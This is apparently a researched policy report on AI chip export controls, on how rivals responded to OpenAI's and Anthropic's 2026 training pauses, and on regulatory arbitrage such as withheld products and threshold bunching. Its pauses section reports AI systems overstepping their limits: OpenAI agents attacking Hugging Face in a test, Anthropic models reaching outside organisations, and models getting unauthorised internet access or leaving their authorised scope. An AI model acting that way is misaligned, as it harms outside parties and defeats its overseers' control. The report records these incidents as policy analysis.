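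The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require chips to carry a mechanism for checking their location. SIA (2026), the American chip makers' trade association, opposed the bill in March, saying it would mandate "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

### States courted by both sides

In October 2023 the US extended its licence requirement to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through them. The list included the Gulf states, which had money and cheap energy for data centres, as well as close business ties with China.

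The United Arab Emirates leaned towards the US. Its leading AI company, G42, sold its shares in Chinese companies and removed Huawei equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In November 2025 the US approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. The controls worked in the UAE partly because the US could offer export licences, which G42 valued more than its Chinese partners.

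China had less to offer. Huawei tried to sell its AI chips in the Gulf and South-east Asia in 2025, but it could spare only small numbers. In May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of them, but her office withdrew the statement within about a day.

### The rule of November 2026

The rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 is mainly an answer to the rental business. Its effects come in four parts, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out:

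- Remote access: a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in certain other countries. That is about 758 H100s.
- Existing data centres: operators that already provided this much had 90 days from 19 November, so until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
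- Risky destinations: any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs a licence, unless the buyer is American-owned and the supplier reports the sale each month.
- Chip design: foreign factories face stricter checks before they make advanced chips for Chinese designers, among others.

The first part puts the work of enforcement on suppliers, who must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre won't tell them, the government presumes that the supplier knew about the Chinese use. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

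Chip export controls also create new bystanders. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the American law firm Holland & Knight, Israeli designers of advanced chips can't qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. The UAE needs licences again, except for transactions among approved companies.

The Commerce Department also claims that renting most of a data centre's capacity to a Chinese company has broken its rules since 2023, and invites violators to report themselves. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. According to Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, the department had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. An operator challenging the rule in court could argue that the department wouldn't have needed the bill if it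 already had that power.

### The first weeks

Many suppliers and lenders went further than the rule required. Buyers may apply for licences, but the government had published no instructions for applying, so Nvidia told Dell and Supermicro to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, says banks and funds delayed or re-examined four loans worth $7.8 billion to data centres with Chinese customers, though nobody had reported a cancellation. The New York Fed's study found that American suppliers had also dropped Chinese customers whom the controls didn't cover.

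Investors expected the rule to hurt the operators. Shares in two Malaysian data centre builders fell nearly 20% in a day, and Alibaba's fell 5%, while SMIC's rose 7%. American cloud companies in Malaysia may gain because their exemption lets them keep importing chips when independent competitors can't.

The Malaysian government moved quickly to show that it was cooperating. On 24 November the US blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related companies. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that one of them, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba. Malaysia told its data centres not to serve any of the seven companies. It also plans to make the data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard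 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The US had threatened to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, which would hurt a country that exports as much as Malaysia does.

### The next ways round

The most obvious gap is in the US itself. National Law Review points out that chips in an American data centre have never been exported, so the rule doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting them there. The American government would have a better chance of identifying the customer and cutting it off, but the company would still get the computing power.

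Regulators expected Chinese companies to restructure or spin off subsidiaries with headquarters elsewhere, so suppliers have to check who controls a customer as well as who owns it. Regulators also tried to cover customers in third countries that train models for Chinese companies. Both checks depend on what a data centre can learn about its tenants, and it may struggle to find out who controls a new company with a Singaporean address and a private backer.

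Chinese developers could also stay under the threshold by splitting their work across data centres. The remote access part of the rule lets a data centre provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. The Chinese estimate for training a model with two trillion parameters was 30,000 chips of roughly H200 strength, which would take 40 such sites. But the rule treats sites that work together as "linked data centers" and counts them as one, and unlinked sites can hardly train one large model together. Splitting up would therefore suit developers who want to run experiments or serve users much better than those who want to train a new frontier model.

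An operator in South-east Asia that loses its Chinese tenants in February may have thousands of servers it can't easily rent out, while buyers in China will pay a premium for them. Malaysian customs officers are already checking whether Nvidia servers imported by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary were re-exported.

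## What rivals did when AI developers paused

In 2026 two American frontier AI developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), slowed themselves down, usually for a few weeks at a time. Their rivals' behaviour in those weeks is the most direct evidence on unilateral slowdowns, though it covers only a few months.

### The claim that others will race ahead

Many people in the industry believe that a company that slows down alone only gives the lead to someone else. The best argument for this is that the companies are close to one another. If a developer stops for longer than its lead, a rival overtakes it and the dangerous models arrive anyway. The new leader chose not to stop and is probably less careful. Meanwhile, the developer that stopped has lost customers, money and staff. It has less influence over government rules and no longer has the most advanced models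 for safety research.

If a developer with a three-month lead pauses for six weeks, the pause delays the frontier by six weeks and halves the lead. If it pauses for six months, the frontier is delayed by only three months, because the rival takes over after three months and ends up three months ahead. As long as the rival's pace stays the same, the delay to the frontier equals the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter.

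The rival in this example has only carried on with its baseline, so it hasn't reacted. A rival might also speed up because of the pause, for instance by spending its new customers' money on more chips, which would be an induced reaction. "Others will race ahead" can mean either thing. We need to know how large the leads are to test the first meaning, and how rivals behave to test the second.

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 people, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories acknowledged that no company could ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow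 down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

### Replies to the claim

One reply is that rivals copy a leader's good practices as well as its products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices, so outsiders can't check his claim.

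Amodei admits that the effect is stronger for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad bargain because even Anthropic's safety standard is far too low.

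Another reply is that rivals share the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, this can be enough to keep two firms at a safe pace if they can watch each other, though it isn't guaranteed to. Axios compares the situation to the classic prisoner's dilemma, in which the players can't watch and respond to each other.

Some people would pause first in the hope that others follow. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project recommends this for the US as a whole in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes that the US stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's government was determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing the race, and the US would have given up part of its lead. Sceptics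 reply that a developer can make such a gesture only once, and that others probably wouldn't follow, as the US did not follow Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing.

These disagreements depend partly on how much time safety work needs. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, that an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. In his November essay, he estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a slowdown by all the American companies would therefore gain a year at most. It might gain somewhat more in practice, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. Lifland thinks safety work needs many years, which makes an agreement with China essential. Amodei also wants coordination with China,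 along with strict export controls to protect the American lead.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. In older versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic delays a dangerous model only as long as it believes it has "a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which cites Axios.

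Semafor reported that Anthropic made the change to avoid slowing its development. The argument is that others will race ahead. A developer can delay the frontier by pausing if it is three months ahead of its rivals, but not if it is level with them.

However, because of the exception, the promise doesn't apply when the companies are closest, which is when each has the most reason to cut corners. Rivals also can't rely on the promise, because Anthropic judges the size of its own lead.

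Even after the new policy, Anthropic took steps toward pausing. In June it became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way of pausing, according to Axios, and in November it unilaterally delayed a training run.

### The pauses of 2026

Three events prompted several of the pauses. In July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to outside organisations during tests. In September, an OpenAI research model got internet access it wasn't supposed to have.

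| When (2026) | Company | What it stopped or put off | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | About 4 months | The model's hacking ability |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Some internal work on its Astra model | Not stated; release began on 3 September | Possibly critical hacking ability |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | 2 weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | July incident |
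| August (disclosed on the 31st) | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Incidents disclosed in July |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Under 2 weeks, until 1 October | September incident |
| October | OpenAI | Planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least 6 weeks, until January | Higher standard of security and alignment |

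The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the end of the September pause, and Reuters reported the shelved release, citing the Wall Street Journal. The table leaves out smaller steps. For example, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

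### Forced pauses and chosen restraint

Incidents forced three of these pauses, OpenAI's in August and September and Anthropic's in August. A company that pauses because it lost control of a system will resume once it has fixed the fault. Such a pause is little evidence of whether the company would hold back when nothing had gone wrong, and it isn't an offer that rivals could match. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

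A forced pause may also set a developer back less than it seems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. If he is right, OpenAI had a selfish reason to pause, whatever its rivals did.

The August work on Astra and the shelved release of GPT-6.1 fall in between. Tests had revealed a problem, and OpenAI acted before the public could use the model. That was more of a choice than stopping after a break-in, because the company could have accepted the risk.

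Anthropic's two longest delays come closest to voluntary restraint. Amodei says Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. This fits the simple version of the claim, that rivals catch up by carrying on. But the estimate is Amodei's own, and a company that wants credit for its restraint has a reason to exaggerate the sacrifice.

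*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic undertook the November delay "proactively" and not because of an incident or a credible concern about one. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. But it accepts that Anthropic did move something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

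Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's forecasting model, however, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. One reason is that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei says makes up for part of the lost time, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports.

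The two estimates don't necessarily conflict. A six-week delay to one model could hurt sales in 2027 but hardly change when AI can automate most AI research. Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's measures, an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to make future models more capable. If Anthropic kept this up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, he predicts it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

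On these figures, the November delay gave rivals little to react to, so if they do nothing, that won't show how they would respond to a long pause.

### What competitors did

The clearest matching response came in September. Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress.
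- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI.

Part of what Altman promised would have happened anyway. He had already told reporters in July that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development, and OpenAI had already brought in outside groups to study the Hugging Face incident. The evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but they could show rivals whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down.

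Anthropic may have imitated OpenAI's pause in August, but the timing is unclear. On 14 August Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. OpenAI announced its pause four days later, and at the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. That pause may have begun before OpenAI's announcement, and Anthropic had also had incidents of its own. Some people credited the "Pacing the Frontier" statement for both pauses, but its effect is just as hard to separate from that of the incidents.

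OpenAI didn't match the November delay. Within hours of Amodei's second essay, it published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals kept comparable standards. OpenAI wants shared standards so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Both companies had slowed down alone and then asked for rules that would bind the others.

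Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed. According to ETV Bharat, he implied on 15 September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and cited Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement. Because Meta had also held back a model, it acted more like its rivals than Zuckerberg's comments suggested.

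Google kept releasing models. On 18 November, during Anthropic's delay, it launched Gemini 4 Neon, which *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

### Chinese developers and governments

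Chinese developers also kept releasing models. DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 Flash model on 21 August, three days after OpenAI announced its two-week pause, and Xiaomi released new open-weight models in September. There is no sign that either company changed its plans because of the American pauses. Chinese developers were short of chips, so they could do little to speed up during a pause of a few weeks.

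The US government refused to slow the industry down. In late September, around the time of OpenAI's second training pause, President Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and he later vowed never to "stifle" AI. He preferred a voluntary accord with the companies. But the government did restrict particular models. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan reported in July.

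Those restrictions matter for the claim because the government applied them to more than one company. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to a rival, but not to one under the same restrictions. The government has shown it can delay a release, though it hasn't tried to set a pace for all developers.

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China. The channel could make a later agreement easier, but it doesn't commit either government to slow down.

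### Why releases don't show that rivals sped up

Google almost certainly decided to build Neon long before Anthropic first disclosed its delay, even though Google's run of releases looks like an attempt to take advantage of the pause. Anthropic disclosed the delay 23 days before Neon launched, which is too little time to pre-train a frontier model, shape its behaviour and test it.

Anthropic also released models during its own pause, so releases during a pause are not evidence that a developer accelerated. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while it was holding back the pre-training of its next model.

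As of December 2026, it is too early to see in new models how rivals reacted to OpenAI's announcement of 18 August or Anthropic's disclosure of 26 October. If a developer needs six months from deciding to build a model to releasing it, a rival that reacted to OpenAI's announcement would release its model in February 2027, and one that reacted to Anthropic's disclosure would do so in late April.

### What would show it

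A few other signs could show that a rival had sped up because of a pause:

- Moved dates: a rival brings a planned release forward or shortens its safety testing. This could happen within weeks, because the model already exists, but outsiders need to know the original date.
- Added compute: a rival orders more chips than it had planned, or moves chips from serving customers to training. Companies were already spending heavily on data centres, so only a departure from earlier plans would count.
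- Lost customers: business users leave the pausing company for a rival, whose extra revenue then pays for faster development.

Customer losses are easiest to find where a company withheld a finished product, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's November delay affected a model that hasn't been trained yet, so any losses from it would come in 2027, when the company would otherwise have had a newer model on sale.

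Investors could react sooner. They bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, after the prospectus disclosed the delay and warned that safety measures could slow the company down compared with its competitors. The shares rose about 7% on the day of Amodei's second essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, as Tech Trenches points out, so the rise may have been unrelated to the essay.

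Faster progress by a rival in 2027 wouldn't show that it had reacted to a pause either, because developers were already speeding up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October. It estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches. Other developers use AI in their research too, so a rival's progress might well have doubled without any pause. Someone who compared that rival's speed before and after a pause would mistake the whole increase for a reaction.

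OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, changes over time. If its rivals did the same, outsiders could check whether one company's progress sped up soon after another paused, and whether companies that hadn't heard about the pause sped up just as much.

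## Relocation, withheld products and legal arbitrage by AI developers

Unlike one company's pause, a law can bind every developer that sells in the same place. But it also gives each of them a reason to try regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a company's location, structure or product so that a stricter rule doesn't apply.

### The rules as they stand

The EU's AI Act and three American state laws are the main rules written for the most powerful AI models. They set which developers have the heaviest duties partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

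| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Anyone who offers such a model in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Document the model, summarise its training data, have a copyright policy; above the threshold, assess and reduce severe risks | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
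| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, by compute and revenue | Similar to California's | January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Act | Large developers, by compute and revenue | Similar, plus audits by outsiders | Enacted by October 2026 |

The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. California's penalties stop at $1 million per violation. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* notes that only a few companies may meet the states' thresholds so far. (A federal order of December 2025 discourages state AI laws, so these may not last.)

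### Moving the office

Sam Altman made the best-known threat to leave the EU in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft. He told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating" (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He was worried that the law might class models like GPT-4 as "high risk". Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, replied that the rules were not negotiable. Two days after making the threat, Altman said that OpenAI had no plans to leave (DW, 2023, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*).

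Altman was threatening to stop selling in Europe, which would have lost OpenAI its European customers. Moving an office out of Europe would not have exempted the company from the AI Act, which applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. SB 53 likewise defines developers by compute and revenue, not location, so a company that moved to Texas but kept its Californian customers would probably still have to comply.

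Threats to leave California have mostly been vague. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill than SB 53, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. A year later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving because state officials were examining its plan to become a for-profit company. OpenAI denied planning to leave, and in October 2025 it promised California's attorney general that it would stay. No frontier developer is known to have left because of SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law in August 2026.

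Associated Press' *Proposed billionaires’ tax in California rattles Silicon Valley, entangles Gov. Newsom* (2026) describes technology leaders who talked of leaving the state over a proposed one-time 5% tax on billionaires' assets. These threats are more believable than threats to move a company, because the tax depends on where a person lives, and a billionaire can move house without moving a company.

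Companies sometimes carry out threats to move. Elon Musk threatened to take Tesla out of California in 2020 after a quarrel with local officials over pandemic closures, and he moved its headquarters to Texas the next year. In 2023 Tesla made Palo Alto, California, its engineering headquarters. The official headquarters had been easy to move, but the company still wanted engineers who lived in the Bay Area. AI developers depend even more on a small group of researchers, many of whom could walk to a competitor's office. California also refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, which makes hiring there easier.

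### Moving the training

AI developers can move training more easily than their offices. A developer in San Francisco can train its models in Texas or Tennessee, and the large American developers already do much of their training outside California because they need cheap land and a lot of electricity. California's SB 53 still applies to them, because it covers developers wherever their data centres are.

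Location matters more for copyright, because copyright law is largely national. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the British company Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its pictures. In 2025 Getty dropped the claim about training because it couldn't show that any of the training had happened in the UK, and the court then rejected most of what remained. Stability presumably used American servers for ordinary commercial reasons rather than to avoid British law, but the case showed other developers that training abroad can defeat such a claim. The EU tried to close this gap in the preamble to its AI Act, which extends the duty to have a copyright policy to every model offered in the EU, wherever it was trained. It is uncertain how far that would hold up in court.

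*The Stanford Review*, a student publication, argues in *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* that money already sunk into data centres stops AI companies from moving between states. That is true of the buildings, so a state that regulated data centres directly, for example their power use, would have more control over existing ones than over those that companies haven't built yet.

### What polluting factories did

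Economists have studied relocation for decades using the term "pollution haven", meaning a place that attracts polluting industry because its rules are lax. The American Clean Air Act is useful for studying relocation because it regulates factories more strictly in counties with dirty air than in counties with clean air.

- Becker and Henderson (2000) found that the stricter rules cut the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26% to 45%.
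- Greenstone (2002) estimated that the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, compared with other counties.
- Hanna (2010) found that American multinationals under the stricter rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.
- Levinson and Taylor (2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico. In the average industry, rising pollution costs explained about 10% of the growth in trade.

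Greenstone's figure overstates the loss to the country because some of the jobs moved to cleaner counties, and the comparison counts each of those jobs twice, as a loss in one place and a gain in the other. The results also suggest that distance matters, since a new factory can avoid the strict rule by opening a few miles away and still serve the same customers with similar workers, but going abroad is harder. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) found that industries with the highest pollution costs tend to be the least mobile, which helps explain why many earlier studies found little effect on trade.

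Air pollution rules apply to the factory, while the AI laws apply mainly to the product or the developer, so these numbers don't carry over directly to AI developers. A closer comparison is California's limits on exhaust from new cars. A carmaker had to meet the limits to sell cars in California wherever it built them, so moving the factory didn't help it avoid them. The pollution studies give a rough idea of what might happen if a government regulated training sites instead.

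### Keeping a product out

Developers have withheld products from some markets, which costs them much less than relocating. Whether withholding a product is profitable depends on how much it would earn in that market and what the developer would risk by offering it there.

Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI subscriptions worldwide, 20% of them in the EU, and keeps 30% of sales as profit. Withdrawing would cost it $600 million of profit a year, while the largest fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would be $300 million. Such a company should stay, even if it thinks a fine is likely.

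A company loses little revenue by withholding a model it gives away. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its free multimodal Llama model, which could handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Space War reports that the issue was the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Meta could still sell advertisements to Europeans without releasing the model. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, which would be about $5.4 billion on Meta's 2023 revenue of about $135 billion. Actual fines are usually far smaller (Meta's largest was €1.2 billion), but even a small chance of one could outweigh the benefit of releasing a product that earned nothing.

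Meta carried out this threat, though it still offered Europeans a text-only version. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta planned to release the multimodal model in the UK, which had kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. So the wording of the law can't have been Meta's whole reason for withholding the model from the EU.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* gives the best measurement of how often AI developers release models later in those markets. In it, GovAI, a British research organisation, compares the US, EU and UK dates of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

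| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies: delayed or not released | 11% | 7% |
| Meta alone | about 26% | about 15% |

That makes 68 cases, counting a model twice if it was late in both places. GovAI attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation, mostly data protection, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them. The EU's tougher enforcement and slower clarification of its data protection rules probably explain the difference from the UK.

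The true number of regulatory delays may be lower than 56, because GovAI inferred the causes from public sources and companies have a reason to blame regulators for a product that wasn't ready. Even if regulation caused all 56, most releases arrived on time, and the delays became rarer. None of the four companies delayed a public release in either place between January and May 2026.

Companies also hold products back from places outside the EU. In 2024 Meta tested facial recognition for verifying identities but left out the EU, the UK, Texas and Illinois, according to Taylor Wessing (2024). Texas and Illinois have strict laws on biometric data, and Meta had paid large settlements in both.

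Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage* reports that Apple won't offer its new assistant, Siri AI, on iPhones or iPads in the EU, but will offer it there on Macs, watches and headsets. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, covers Apple's phone and tablet systems but not its Mac system. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, applies to all of these devices, so the Digital Markets Act seems to be the cause, as Apple claims. Apple may still have had a choice. It dislikes the act and may hope that disappointed customers will press the EU to soften it.

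Customers also react when a developer withholds a product. In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the Italian data protection authority, then restored it with changes the authority had asked for. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while use of tools that bypass internet blocks rose in Italy. A regulator that expects to protect citizens by having a product withheld should allow for people who reach it anyway.

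Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that shops and sends emails for its user, in the UK in November 2026 after talks with regulators. The data protection regulator spoke to Meta before the launch and got it to accept voluntary monitoring, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The competition regulator said its own talks had led to fairer terms, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*.

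### Refusing the code, or complying late

The AI Act leaves developers some choice about how to show they comply. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow and use as evidence. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025).

A developer that refuses to sign the code must still follow the law and "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It can also expect more scrutiny and larger fines than the signatories, judging by Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). Meta has evidently accepted these consequences. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including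 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta or any of the leading Chinese developers. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Meta also can't avoid all of the AI Act's duties by giving its models away, because the Act exempts open-source models from only some duties and doesn't extend that exemption to the most powerful models. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 but wants to keep a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

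Some developers have complied late. The AI Act requires a public summary of the data used to train each model. When the Commission's power to enforce this began, researchers at Trinity College Dublin found 39 summaries and thought that 20 models still lacked one (AIAL, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). If they are right, about a third of the required summaries were missing a year after the duty took effect. Before enforcement began, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that the developers were delaying, each waiting for someone else to publish the first full summary.

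Developers could also keep a model away from the regulator. In May 2026 the EU had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model, although the UK's AI Security Institute had tested it. The Commission's spokesman could say only that talks continued (The Decoder, *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). The EU eventually got access (Euronews, 2026, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*). By then the Commission had its powers to evaluate models, and in November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

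Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover models a developer never releases to the public, so keeping a model inside the company may not be a way to avoid the Act either.

### Staying below the threshold

Any rule with a size limit gives companies a reason to stay just under it, which economists call bunching. French companies take on many extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, and unusually many report 49. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated that the rules cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found a much smaller pile-up in payroll records than in tax records, apparently because some companies had changed the headcount they reported without changing how many people they employed.

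Companies on the American stock market behave similarly. Several rules there take effect when the shares held by outsiders exceed a certain value, and Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found companies bunching below these thresholds. They used how far companies went to stay below the thresholds to estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value.

A frontier developer has much less reason to shrink to avoid regulation. A California penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company above the $500 million threshold, and releasing a weaker model would cost the company far more in lost sales. Bunching just below a threshold is more likely among smaller developers whose next model would take them just over it.

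They have several ways to stay under it, some easier to block than others:

- Splitting the company: SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates together, so a subsidiary with few sales doesn't help.
- Splitting the training: SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning. A model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in its first training and 3 × 10^25 afterwards comes to 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the line.
- Using less compute: a developer can distil someone else's model, or let its own model compute for longer when it answers. LawAI warns that such techniques may leave capable models below a threshold.
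- Having no product: a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but almost no sales stays below the revenue line, however powerful its models are.

Critics made a similar objection to SB 1047, which also used a training-cost threshold. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), they argued that a fixed number would eventually catch ordinary models and miss efficient ones with dangerous abilities. The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act counted some models distilled from a frontier model as frontier models.

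Nobody can yet run the French test on AI models, because developers often keep their compute figures secret and few models lie near the thresholds. The French payroll records suggest that regulators should also check the figures developers report to them.

### The Brussels effect

A company may follow the strictest rule everywhere instead of avoiding it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. She argued that a jurisdiction's rules spread when it has a large market, strict standards and the ability to enforce them, when the rules cover something that can't easily move (such as consumers), and when making separate versions for different places costs more than making one.

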